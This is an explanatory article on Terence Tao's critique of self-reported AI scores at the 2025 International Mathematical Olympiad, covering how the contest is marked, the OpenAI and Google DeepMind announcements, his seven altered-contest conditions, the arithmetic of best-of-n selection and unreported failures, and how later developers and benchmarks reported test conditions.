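# Terence Tao's critique of self-reported AI results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

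## The 2025 olympiad and the AI results announced after it

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), first held in 1959, is a yearly contest for school students. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work alone on six problems that require written proofs. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of their AI systems had scored 35 points out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. Hours after the first announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao posted a short thread on the social network Mastodon, arguing that such a score means little to a reader who does not know the conditions under which it was achieved.

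Tao is a regular user of AI tools and a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He became the olympiad's youngest gold medallist in 1988, according to the Australian Maths Trust (2025), which announced that he would attend the 2025 event as Patron of the IMO and lecture to the students. AI systems have since gone far beyond school problems, into research mathematics. Tao used the olympiad to illustrate a more general point about reported scores, and readers need to know how the contest runs to understand the example.

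### The contest and its marking

The exam takes two days, and on each day contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper. They may not talk to one another or to their team leader, who is often a professional mathematician. Each problem is worth 7 points. The 2025 exam was held on Australia's Sunshine Coast on 15 and 16 July, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025).

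Because the answers are arguments and not just numbers, official graders called coordinators judge them and agree each mark with the contestant's team leader. Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2024 and 2025 who blogs as vEnhance, describes the procedure in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025). The coordinators for a problem first try to solve it themselves. Then, before seeing any student's work, they write a mark scheme that fixes how many points each kind of partial progress earns. After the exam, coordinators and leaders read the scripts separately and meet to settle the score. The leader makes the best honest case for the student, and the coordinators try to hold every country to the same standard.

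The mark schemes are confidential and can be strict. Problem 3 in 2025 concerned a function on the positive integers, and a student's marks depended on whether they had proved a statement for some prime, for all sufficiently large primes or for all odd primes. Several times vEnhance had to call over the problem's captain to assure a leader that the scheme was that strict.

Medals depend on rank, so the score needed for one changes from year to year. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) quotes the regulations, which limit medals to half the contestants unless two thirds of the jury agree to exceed that. The ratio of gold to silver to bronze should be roughly 1:2:3. The gold cutoff rose from 29 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, according to the IMO's *Results* page. The 2025 contest had 630 contestants from 110 countries. The jury awarded 72 gold medals, 104 silver medals with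 a cutoff of 28 points, and 145 bronze medals with a cutoff of 19.

Many students reached the gold cutoff of 35 with five perfect solutions and a zero on the sixth problem. vEnhance counts 45 students tied at 35, so a cutoff one point higher would have left only 27 golds. All three of Britain's gold medallists scored five sevens and a zero.

The paper's difficulty explains the pile-up. Problem 3 was meant to be hard, but vEnhance, jet-lagged, got up at five in the morning to try it, had written a full solution by six, and knew then that the cutoffs would be high. Problem 6 was much harder. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. According to the programmer Simon Willison's (2025) blog post *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, six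 of the 630 contestants got full marks on it and only 55 more scored anything. Five contestants got a perfect 42 overall, according to The Sun's *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold level scores*.

### Two announcements

OpenAI was the first to announce a result, on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony. The researcher Alexander Wei announced it in a series of posts on X, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Wei wrote that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points under the same rules as the human contestants. Three former IMO medallists had marked each proof independently and settled the scores by unanimous agreement. Wei put the proofs online, but the model stayed private, and OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability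 for several months. Scientific American (2025) reported that a three-person team had started the project a few months before the contest.

Google DeepMind followed with its own result on 21 July. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported that a version of the company's Gemini model had scored 35 points. IMO coordinators had marked its solutions using the criteria they applied to students. The company had also attempted the 2024 problems, using two specialised systems that scored 28, one point short of gold. Reuters noted in *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* that no AI system had reached the gold threshold before 2025.

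Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, for a score of 35 points. *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes five easy-to-medium problems and one hard one that required nearly every skill an olympiad problem can demand. The matching scores are weak evidence that the systems are equally strong, because solvers of quite different strength will get the same score on an exam like this.

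Losing one mark on any of the five proofs would have reduced either system's score to 34, a silver. The choice of marker hardly matters for a clean and complete proof, which earns 7 under any scheme, but it matters when a proof has a small gap or is hard to follow. OpenAI's proofs were written in an odd, clipped style that divided their first readers. Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025) is an online discussion among users of Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One participant found the proofs so unreadable that the score would depend on the grader's charity, while Jiang skimmed a few and thought them quite clear. A contributor to another online discussion, *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, went through OpenAI's published answers to problems 1, 4 and 5. This reader thought the answer to problem 4 went round in circles a lot,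 but that all of the answers contained a valid proof and would most likely get full marks. These outside checks tended to support OpenAI's own verdict, though they were informal and did not cover all five problems.

The anger that weekend was mostly about timing. A volunteer grader wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's post appeared within an hour of the students receiving their medals. The grader complained that press coverage then shifted to the AI systems, and that employees of another AI company brought laptops to the celebration dinner and asked graders to mark their model's solutions there. Joseph Myers, who was at the contest, spoke to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, at the closing party. He reported in Jiang's discussion that the jury and coordinators generally felt that announcing so soon was "rude and inappropriate" and that companies should wait at least a week.

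OpenAI says it did what the IMO asked. Its researcher Noam Brown, whom Willison quotes, said that before publishing, OpenAI had spoken to an IMO board member, who asked it to wait until the award ceremony was over. He said the company posted after the ceremony, at about six in the evening local time, and that nobody had requested a longer delay. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described a broader request, saying the board had originally asked all AI labs to hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received the acclaim they deserved.

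Both accounts may be accurate, because Google DeepMind had an arrangement with the IMO and OpenAI did not. About two months earlier, Brown said, the IMO had emailed OpenAI about taking part in a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because its research was on reasoning in ordinary language, and it never heard of an ordinary-language option. It could easily have missed what the companies in the arrangement had agreed to, though that does not settle whether it should have asked. Google DeepMind announced its result two days after the ceremony, also well short of the week that coordinators wanted, though Hassabis said the company had received permission.

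The quarrel stemmed from the IMO's lack of published rules for AI entries. No public document set how many attempts a system could make, who would mark the result, or when a company could announce it. On 28 June, more than two weeks before the exam, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote in Jiang's discussion that nobody knew which companies would take part, or which would keep quiet after a poor result, and that this made him "a bit nervous about possible chaos". Myers pointed out the same day that the mark schemes are not public. He wrote that any developer who wanted marks comparable with the students' should have approached the organisers some time before, to arrange for coordinators to grade its scripts.

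### What the IMO did and did not confirm

On 19 July, the olympiad's closing day, the IMO issued a statement about AI, which a participant copied into Jiang's discussion. It said that the organisers had invited a selection of AI companies to show their work to students at a fringe event, and that these companies had also privately tested closed-source models on the year's problems. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, found the progress exciting but said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing power used, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. The IMO could say that a correct proof is valid, whether a student or an AI model produced it.

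Dolinar was describing a general limit that applied equally to the companies that had cooperated. The statement could not have been a rebuke to OpenAI, because it mentions a presentation due "later this morning" and OpenAI's post went up that evening.

Two days later, Dolinar sounded much warmer in Google DeepMind's announcement. "We can confirm that Google DeepMind has reached the much-desired milestone," he said, adding that graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. At the foot of the same page, Luong and Lockhart explain that the IMO had confirmed the submitted answers were complete and correct, but had not reviewed the company's system, processes or underlying model. Dolinar's statement therefore need not be read as a retreat from the closing-day caution.

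The two statements are consistent because certifying a proof is separate from certifying the conditions under which it was produced. Anyone who knows enough mathematics can check a proof line by line without knowing who wrote it or how long it took, but they can't determine those conditions from the text. Suppose a student writes a proof of problem 1 in an hour, alone in the exam hall, and a professor picks a word-for-word identical proof out of a thousand attempts by a machine. A coordinator should give both proofs 7 points, but only the student's is evidence of what its author can do in an exam.

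A student's IMO medal depends on both invigilators, who supervise the exam, and coordinators, who mark the scripts. The IMO marked Google DeepMind's scripts but did not supervise its attempt, so the word "officially" in the company's headline can refer only to the marking. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, says that even claims of official grading went too far. The IMO neither supervised OpenAI's attempt nor marked its scripts, and Myers did not believe that any of the 91 coordinators at the contest had assessed them. Publishing the proofs partly made up for this, since any competent reader could check them. But readers of either announcement had only what the company chose to tell them about the time limit, the absence of outside tools and the number of attempts behind each answer.

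## What Tao argued and what Tao declined to judge

Tao's three-post thread was about why those conditions matter. He opened by rejecting the common tendency to talk as if a task is either within the ability of current AI tools or beyond it. He wrote that capability varies by "several orders of magnitude" (several factors of ten), depending on what resources and assistance a tool gets and on how people report its results.

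A model might solve a certain olympiad problem one time in five, at a thousand dollars a try, and only if a person restates the problem first. A simple "yes" or "no" to whether the model can solve the problem leaves out these details, and two developers with identical models could honestly give different answers.

Tao had applied the same idea in July 2024 to AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, Google DeepMind systems that came within a point of gold that year. He called their result great work, but noted that the systems needed a lot of computing for each problem and that people had helped translate the problems into formal language. He also wrote that they were "not directly comparable" with NuminaMath, a model that had just won a prize for AI mathematics. NuminaMath ran without human help and used orders of magnitude fewer resources, but it solved easier problems with numerical answers.

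A more recent contest, First Proof, which sets AI systems research-level problems, supports Tao's premise. Nature reported that a team from the University of California, Los Angeles, finished ahead of OpenAI's own team. The UCLA team used a scaffold, a program that makes ChatGPT try, check and revise its answers, while OpenAI's team ran ChatGPT without one. The sample was small, with four teams and ten problems.

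### Seven changes to a human contest

Tao illustrated the premise with people. He took the olympiad that had just ended and asked what would happen to its difficulty if the organisers altered the format or let a team leader bend the rules. He listed seven changes, in this order:

1. The students get several days for each question. The real exam works out at 90 minutes each, so three full days would be 48 times as long. They could follow an idea to a dead end, start again, and still have time to look for gaps in the proof. Tao added a science-fiction version in which the exam still lasts four and a half hours, but the leader puts the students in an expensive, energy-hungry "time acceleration machine" where months or years go by. This is an image of heavy computing. A thousand processors running for four and a half hours do 4,500 hours of work, or about six months' worth, and a developer could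 still truthfully report that the system kept to the students' time limit.

2. Before the exam, the leader rewords the questions to suit the students. Part of the difficulty of an olympiad problem is finding a useful way to set it up, and the leader has now done some of that. The human help with formal language in 2024 was a change of this kind.

3. The students get unlimited use of calculators, algebra software, formal proof assistants, textbooks and the internet. They could test small cases in seconds and look up a theorem they had forgotten. A proof assistant would catch a false step before a coordinator saw it.

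4. All six members of the team work on the same problem at once and tell each other about partial progress and dead ends. One student's failed approach then saves the other five from trying it, and anything that one of them proves is available to all.

5. The leader nudges the students towards promising approaches and steps in when one of them spends too long on a direction that the leader knows is unlikely to work. A very small hint can be enough. One contributor to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* would call it cheating if the prompt for problem 4 of the 2025 paper contained the number 6 anywhere. Every correct answer to that problem is a multiple of 6.

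6. Each of the six students hands in a solution to the leader, who submits only the best one for each question and throws the rest away. No student has done any better, but the score now reflects the team's best work on each problem. AI researchers call this best-of-n selection, where n is the number of attempts. The same comparison with students appears in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, with the remark that human scores would likely improve too if contestants had this option.

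7. If no student produces a satisfactory solution, the leader submits nothing, and the team silently withdraws without anyone noting that it took part. The failure never enters the record, so the success rate of the teams that remain looks higher than it was.

The students still technically write the solutions themselves in every version. But Tao wrote that a team that might not always reach bronze under standard conditions might reliably reach gold under some of the altered ones.

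Tao listed different kinds of changes without sorting them. Extra days, tools and teamwork add resources. Students who have them do solve more problems, so the score measures a real ability, though it may have taken more resources than the reader assumes. Rewritten questions and hints add human help, so some of the credit belongs to the team leader. Submitting only the best solution and withdrawing after a failure change only what outsiders see, not how well anyone works.

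Best-of-n selection is harder to judge when the contestant is a machine. Six students sit the exam anyway, so choosing among their scripts takes the leader little extra effort, whereas an AI developer has to pay for every extra attempt. It also matters who chooses. If an employee picks the best attempt, a person has helped, but if the model picks it unaided, it seems fair to count telling good proofs from bad as part of the system's ability. A developer who reports only that a system made several attempts leaves it unclear whether a person or the model chose among them.

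### How much selection and silence can do

Tao did not quantify these changes, but the effects of selecting the best answers and leaving failures unreported are easy to calculate. The two illustrative examples below are not Tao's.

Suppose a system solves any given problem with probability 0.3 on one attempt, and each answer is either fully right or worthless. If it makes six attempts and submits the best, all six fail with probability 0.7^6, or about 0.12, so at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.88. The effect is much larger over a whole exam. Solving five given problems would earn a gold-medal score, and the same model's chance of doing so is 0.3^5, or about 0.002, with one attempt at each problem and 0.88^5, or about 0.53, with six.

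The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the selector always recognises a correct proof when there is one. Relaxing either assumption shrinks the gain:

| Conditions | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all five |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Six independent attempts, perfect selector | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Six independent attempts, selector finds a correct proof 80% of the time | 0.71 | 0.18 |
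| Six attempts, half of all problems out of reach, perfect selector | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Six attempts that always succeed or fail together | 0.30 | 0.002 |

The row with half of all problems out of reach shows the effect of correlation between attempts. Here the system has a 0.6 chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half and no chance of solving the others, so its average is still 0.3. Extra attempts help a great deal, but only with the problems it can solve. Real attempts by one model are probably correlated to some degree, since they share the same training and weaknesses.

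The selector matters just as much. A selector that picks at random brings the chance back to 0.3, however many attempts there are. For proofs in ordinary language, a good selector has to detect a missing case or a false step, which is close to the work coordinators do. Lean checks for these errors automatically, so selection is nearly free of error as long as the formal statement matches the problem.

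If teams that fail stay silent, the announced results overstate the success rate even when nobody selects among them. Suppose ten teams enter a contest, each with an independent 10% chance of a gold-medal score, and any team that falls short says nothing. The chance that all ten fall short is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that the public hears of at least one gold. Every announced result would be a gold, even though the true success rate is 10%.

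The announced golds are real in that those teams did write the proofs, but they could mislead readers about future results. A team that has just announced a gold still has only a 10% chance of another on a new paper of the same difficulty. If the teams differ in strength, a gold is some evidence that its winner is one of the stronger ones, but nobody can judge how much evidence without knowing how many teams tried. A single developer can create the same problem by testing ten versions of a system and announcing the one that did well.

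Tao gave figures for cost in another post within a week of the thread. If a tool spends $1,000 of computing on each attempt at an olympiad-level problem and succeeds 20% of the time, a solution costs $5,000 on average, assuming independent trials. A developer who reported only the successful trials would make the cost look like $1,000. Tao added that the true cost could be higher than $5,000 if checking the answers is expensive or if the failures are correlated.

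Unreported failures are still a source of complaint about AI results in research mathematics. In August 2026 Willison (2026) discussed a set of OpenAI proofs that came with Lean versions, and thought the company had been decently transparent. But OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without reaching a solution. A computer check can establish that a proof is correct, but not how many other attempts failed.

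### The conclusion and the refusal

Tao wrote that one should be wary of overly simple like-for-like comparisons between AI systems on contests such as the IMO unless there is a controlled test method that the competing teams did not choose for themselves. He applied the same caution to comparisons between those systems and the human contestants.

That sentence requires that the test be controlled and that someone other than the competitors set it. A developer who fixes sensible conditions, sticks to them and reports them in full meets the first requirement but not the second, because the developer still chose the conditions. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, recommends Tao's thread and also calls for publicly specified parameters and an arbiter from outside the AI companies.

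In June 2025, the month before the contest, Tao had roughly described how such a test could work. AI systems would get the same problems as the contestants, at the same time and for the same period, and would have to answer in ordinary language, with the same judges grading them. These rules would set the time limit and the marking but would not limit computing power or the number of attempts, so by Tao's later argument the test would need more rules.

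Near the end of the thread, Tao wrote that he would not comment on any "self-reported AI competition performance results" whose methodology the developers had not disclosed before the competition. An early reader of the thread noticed that this sentence was missing at first and that Tao had added it about three hours later. In a further edit, Tao wrote that his comments were "not specific to any single result of this nature".

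Tao went further than his conclusion by declining to discuss a whole class of results. Someone wary of a comparison could still discuss the result at length. The cut-off is also strict, because it would exclude even a developer who published every detail the day after the contest.

The strictness helps prevent selective reporting. Suppose a developer tries three set-ups on the problems, finds that one reaches gold, and describes only that one, accurately and in full. The description is true, but a reader cannot tell that there were two others. If the developer had named one set-up beforehand, the choice could not have depended on the results. An advance announcement also puts the developer's participation on record, so people would notice a silent withdrawal. Medical researchers register their trials before they begin for much the same reason.

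Official marking does not by itself meet Tao's condition, which concerns method. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other* reports that Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's olympiad project, said no evaluation outside the IMO's grading guideline could claim a gold-medal level, but that requirement concerns marking. IMO marking is well controlled, since competitors have no say in the mark scheme that vEnhance describes. But coordinators see only the script, which earns the same marks however it was produced, and they have nothing to mark if a team withdraws. Using coordinators removes the worry that a developer's own graders were too generous, but all seven of Tao's changes would still be possible.

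Tao did not say whether his refusal to judge self-reported results covers a result that coordinators have marked. One could argue that such a result is not self-reported, because outsiders scored it, although the company still provides the account of how its system produced the answers. Tao's general warning about comparisons applies either way, because the company chose the method.

Earlier on the day he posted the thread, Tao had raised the issue in a separate post, although the thread's timing led many readers to take it as a reply to OpenAI. According to a commenter who quoted it, the earlier post said that nobody had set up an official controlled competition for AI models at the 2025 IMO, and that hopefully the next year would bring "a controlled environment to get some scientific comparisons and evaluations". Another commenter summarised this as Tao expecting proper methodology by the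 next year, which slightly overstates the hope expressed in the quoted words.

Mastodon encodes the time of posting in the number at the end of a post's web address. For Tao's post, that number gives 03:32 UTC on 19 July, which was 1:32 p.m. at the contest and more than four hours before OpenAI's announcement. The same calculation on a January 2025 post by Tao matches its displayed posting time to the second. The number cannot be used to detect later edits to the wording, but it is good evidence that Tao was asking for a controlled test before OpenAI had announced anything.

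In the thread, Tao did not accuse anyone of cheating or call any proof wrong. The leader who hands out hints is part of a metaphor, and Tao did not attribute any of the seven changes to a particular company. His argument does not depend on errors in the published solutions, because a valid proof stays valid under all of the altered formats.

Tao also did not claim in the thread that AI is weak at mathematics, and his other remarks count against that reading. In September 2024 he compared working with an OpenAI model to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026) reports that by March 2026 he was calling current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do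 Math* (2026), he said in a talk that AI is pretty good at providing and verifying proofs. He saw the difficulty in the next stage, when people have to evaluate and explain what the machines have proved.

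## How far test conditions changed the scores

The developers' accounts show which of Tao's seven changes applied to their systems in 2025. Besides OpenAI and Google DeepMind, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Harmonic (a start-up that builds AI for mathematics) reported high scores, both using systems that write proofs in Lean.

OpenAI's account comes from posts by Alexander Wei and Noam Brown, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), and from a later team interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Luong and Lockhart described Google DeepMind's conditions. The other two companies published technical papers, Chen, Gu, Huang and colleagues' *Seed-Prover* (2025) and the Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025). The table gives each company's own account, except for the "no" for Google DeepMind's tools, which comes from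 Willison.

| Change | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | ByteDance | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time | No: two 4.5-hour sessions | No: within 4.5 hours | Yes: three days, then more for problem 1 | Not stated |
| Reworded problems | No | No | Yes: experts wrote formal versions | Yes: staff wrote formal versions |
| Tools | No | No | Lean, geometry engine | Lean, geometry engine, programming tools |
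| Pooled work | Parallel agents, details withheld | Explored and combined several solutions | Shared store of proved lemmas | Many parallel runs |
| Hints | Not stated | General tips, collection of solutions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Picking the best attempt | Not stated | Not stated | Lean check | Lean check |

A developer that withdrew silently would not appear in the table. Google DeepMind and ByteDance sent their proofs to the IMO, so at least the organisers would have known if either had failed.

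OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept to the students' time limit, but that limit doesn't restrict how much computing a system can use. Brown wrote that OpenAI's model thinks for hours. He told Sequoia Capital that the team had also scaled up parallel computing, with a "multi-agent component" that the team probably could not describe in much detail. Google's system also worked on several solutions at once. Both systems resemble Tao's example of six students pooling their work, and neither company's account says how many processes it ran or what they cost.

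OpenAI's method for arriving at one submitted proof per problem is less clear. Wei said in the interview that he followed the model's partial progress during the run and checked the proofs by hand, although outside graders were also going to mark them. Nothing he said suggests that he chose among rival proofs, but the team did not explain how each proof was selected. On problem 6, the model used a lot of computing before returning "no answer". Wei wrote that it "knew" it had no correct solution. This is some evidence that the system could judge its own work, which it would need to do to select a proof without human help.

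Google DeepMind disclosed more assistance. Its instructions to Gemini included general tips on approaching IMO problems, and it gave the model access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. Students get similar advice for years before the IMO, so the tips seem a mild form of help. The collection is harder to judge because Luong and Lockhart did not specify whether Gemini could consult it during the run, as in an open-book exam, or only learned from it beforehand. Brown wrote that OpenAI's run used no retrieval, so its model could not look up stored documents while it worked.

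### The answer inside the formal statement

The Lean systems could not start until a person had written each problem in formal language. If a problem requires only a proof, the person just has to translate it carefully. But in 2025 only problem 2 was of that kind. The other five required contestants to find something, such as all possible values of a number, and then prove their answer.

Lean checks definite claims, so the formal version of a problem that asks for an answer normally has to contain that answer. For problem 4, including the answer reveals at least as much as the stray 6 that one commenter would have called cheating, so it matters a great deal who worked out the answer.

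Both companies say a language model proposed the candidate answers. ByteDance used one of its own, Seed1.6-Thinking, before the experts translated the problems, and Harmonic used one with basic programming tools. This addresses the worst suspicion, that a person simply supplied the answers. But neither company explained how many candidates its model proposed or who decided which to formalise. A translator who already knew the right answer could spare the system a long search for a proof of a false statement.

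Harmonic also used a technique with no close counterpart in Tao's list. When the model failed to solve a problem, the company retrained it on its own attempts at that problem and let it try again. The model had more than 200 billion parameters, and many copies of the reasoning process ran in parallel. The main text of *Aristotle* gives neither a running time nor a cost for the five proofs, so the result is hard to compare with anyone else's.

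### One system, three possible scores

ByteDance comes closest to a natural experiment, because it reported results for the same system on the same problems at two times. The IMO's deadline for AI submissions was 18 July, two days after the students' second exam. ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's research team, announced that its system had proved four problems and part of another by then. The IMO certified a silver-medal score of 30 points, with marks of 2, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 0 on the six problems.

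The missing five points were on problem 1. The team continued searching after the deadline and completed that proof, which would have raised the total to 35, enough for gold. As far as the company's account shows, the extra points came from more searching.

A stricter time limit would probably have cut the score much further. *Seed-Prover* describes three levels of effort. The light setting takes an hour or two and lets the system revise each of 8 to 16 attempts up to 8 to 16 times, using error messages from Lean. The medium setting also has the system work separately on proving difficult intermediate steps (lemmas). The heavy setting takes days. The system starts with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, tries to prove or disprove each one, and builds a final proof from the most useful results.

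The geometry engine solved problem 2 in two seconds once a person had formulated it, and the medium setting was enough for problem 5. Problems 1, 3 and 4 needed the heavy setting. If those runs really took days, a student's time limit would have left the system with at most two complete proofs. Assuming the proof of problem 5 came quickly enough, its score would have been an estimated 14 points plus any partial credit, and the bronze cutoff was 19. Tao had suggested the same range, from no medal to gold, for his imaginary team.

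The same paper shows the effect on PutnamBench, a set of 657 formal problems from an American undergraduate contest. The system solved 201 problems on the light setting, and running the rest on the medium setting raised the total to 331. The system also solved one problem from the 2022 olympiad on the light setting, which ByteDance equates to generating between 64 and 256 complete proofs, but needed a budget of 8,192 proofs to solve it without revision.

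The distinction between the two olympiad scores soon blurred. ByteDance's results section lists four problems solved and a fifth solved after the competition, but its abstract says only that the company took part in the IMO and fully proved five. Harmonic's paper then credited ByteDance with a gold-medal score. In December, *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reported that a newer version of ByteDance's system had proved the same five problems within 16.5 hours. That improvement reflects a better model as well as any change in test conditions.

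### Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without a scaffold

Two outside groups tested the same public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 2025 problems and got very different results. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside five other models for *MathArena*, a project that runs models on new competitions soon after the problems appear, before developers can train on them.

Each model gave four answers to every problem. For each answer, it wrote 32 proofs, judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and submitted the winner. Two human judges marked each submission using the project's own mark scheme, without knowing which model had written it.

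GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the contest, had the highest average, 16.0 points out of 42 (38%). Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3, and the other four models averaged between 2.9 and 7.0. None of the six reached the bronze cutoff. One run through the six problems cost about $108 with Gemini and $54 with GPT-5.

These scores already include a generous form of best-of-n selection. One judge looked briefly at some of the raw proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without it. This rough estimate suggests that selection multiplied the scores several times, but no model won a medal even with selection.

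Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, put the same Gemini model in a scaffold that had it first write a solution and then try to improve it. The second step matters because Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) for thinking at a time, and the first draft nearly always used them all.

The model then receives a new prompt to act as a strict grader and list every error or gap in the proof. It can review that list to remove mistaken complaints, then it revises the proof and checks it again. The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times, and rejects it if serious faults persist. Huang and Yang ran the procedure "some number of times", with no web search, code or other tools.

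They reported correct solutions to five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later with Grok 4 and GPT-5. They gave this as an accuracy of about 85.7%. Five out of six is 83.3%, while 85.7% would correspond to 36 points out of 42.

In the first two versions of the paper, Huang and Yang told Gemini to try mathematical induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry, which uses coordinates, on problem 2. For the third version, they removed these hints and changed nothing else in the prompt or code. Gemini still produced both proofs but needed more computation. They concluded that the hints had reduced the computation needed but hadn't given Gemini a new ability.

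That seems a fair reading of the two problems, but the hints may have saved a lot of search. MathArena's judges had given Gemini an average of 1.0 out of 7 on problem 1 and zero on problem 2, so the hints were for two of the problems on which it scored lowest. They named a standard method but gave no step of the proof. If even such broad hints reduced the search noticeably, a reader needs to know about them before comparing costs.

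The move from 13.3 points to five solved problems does not cleanly measure the scaffold's effect, because the first result is an average and the second is closer to a best case. MathArena fixed the number of attempts in advance and averaged the scores of four answers. Huang and Yang presented one successful proof per problem and did not state how many runs they needed. They also named no outside grader for the olympiad proofs, though they printed them in full for others to check. The two papers give different starting scores for Grok 4. Balunovic and colleagues list 5.0 points, or 11.9%, while Huang and Yang quote MathArena's figure as 21.4%.

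For these reasons, Huang and Yang went too far when they wrote that the gain with GPT-5 isolates the contribution of their scaffold. Their proofs, if correct, can show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was able to solve problems it had failed in the simpler test. Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the difference, because MathArena had already allowed 32 attempts per answer and all four of the chosen answers to problem 2 scored zero. Feedback and revision probably account for much of the improvement.

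Better evidence comes from a contest for university students held after Huang and Yang released their code. MathArena, an outside group, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro again, with and without the scaffold, on problems that neither the model nor the scaffold's designers could have seen. The model scored 94.5% with the scaffold, which would have placed third among 434 human contestants, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed 92nd. The problems were evidently easier for Gemini than the olympiad's, so the gain may not be as large on olympiad problems.

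### When everyone gets full marks

The 2025 olympiad was a poor test of the effect of extra resources above a certain level. Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by the coordinator Evan Chen, which put five problems at 25 or below and problem 6 at 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated that low. More computing could help a system reach 35 points, but further improvement would barely change its score until it could make progress on problem 6. OpenAI made a large but unsuccessful effort on that problem, which added no points to its score.

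By 2026 the leading public models were scoring at or near the maximum. Cline, a company that makes an AI coding agent, tested eight models on that year's problems. According to Plushcap's summary, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41. Two AI models graded the anonymised proofs, and a third settled disagreements.

Once several models reach 42, the main differences left to compare are time and cost. Suppose that one model needs two hours and $50 of computing for a perfect paper, while another needs 16 hours and $30. Their scores would tie, but the second model took eight times as long, and nearly twice the nine hours that students get for the whole exam. Choosing between them depends on whether saving 14 hours is worth $20. Neither measure depends only on the model, since running time varies with the load on a company's servers and prices are a commercial decision.

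Claims of low cost need as much scrutiny as claims of high scores. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* announced the cheapest gold-level result from Cline's test. For 12 cents, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with downloadable weights, scored 30 points, one above that year's gold cutoff. Plushcap puts the cost of Claude Fable 5's best run at about $17.20, roughly 140 times as much.

Cline took each model's best score on each problem over several attempts, and its 12-cent price for DeepSeek covers only those best attempts. Even if DeepSeek needed ten times as many runs, the total would be only about $1.20, so the finding that a gold-level score had become very cheap probably holds. The medal is less certain, because a stricter grader could have turned it into a silver by removing only two marks.

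## Agreement, objections and the rules written since

On 28 June 2025, three weeks before the thread and before anyone had a result to defend, Joseph Myers and Kevin Buzzard described in Jiang's online discussion what a fair AI entry would require. Their requirements included some of what Tao later asked for.

Myers wanted the coordinators who had marked the students' work on a problem, rather than the AI's developers, to mark the AI's work on it. He accepted that a system might make many attempts, but the AI itself would have to select what to submit, and it could submit only about as much text as a human would. Without that length limit, a system could put a hundred attempts in one script and leave the coordinators to find the good one. Buzzard also objected to company staff picking the best of a hundred attempts.

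Buzzard also worried that a company whose system works in Lean could write its own formal version of a problem, and privately try several versions until the system made progress on one. That would combine rewording with selection, and no coordinator would see it. He had emailed the organisers some time earlier to suggest an official Lean translation, but they had not replied. ByteDance and Harmonic each used their own formal versions.

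Another participant, Patrick Massot, had heard that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof team did not want to compete in 2025, because a gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. Massot added that this might be a bluff, and the company did enter, with Gemini. The remark is second-hand, but it describes a plausible reason for a developer to stay silent about its results once people expect it to succeed.

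After the contest, two of its markers focused on the word "official". *IMO 2025* argues that asking a couple of graders for their opinion is very different from submitting work through channels endorsed by the contest's leading officials. Another coordinator objected that a verdict given over a laptop at the closing party would lack the mark scheme and discussion behind a normal score. This coordinator also pointed out that the IMO publishes a student's score on a problem even when it is zero, while companies did not have to publish theirs. The complaint about informal marking applies more to the laptop episode than to Google DeepMind's result, which the IMO's president publicly confirmed.

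vEnhance was impressed by how far language models had come in a year and congratulated the researchers. He still found medal comparisons between people and computers "more distracting than helpful", and referred readers to Tao. His own remedy was to read the problems and the solutions instead of the headlines.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, repeated Tao's point about submitting the best of several attempts in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. She also made two arguments that Tao had not made in his thread. She argued that olympiad questions are unlike the ones professional mathematicians try to answer, some of which take years, and she wanted AI-generated proofs in a form that a proof assistant can check.

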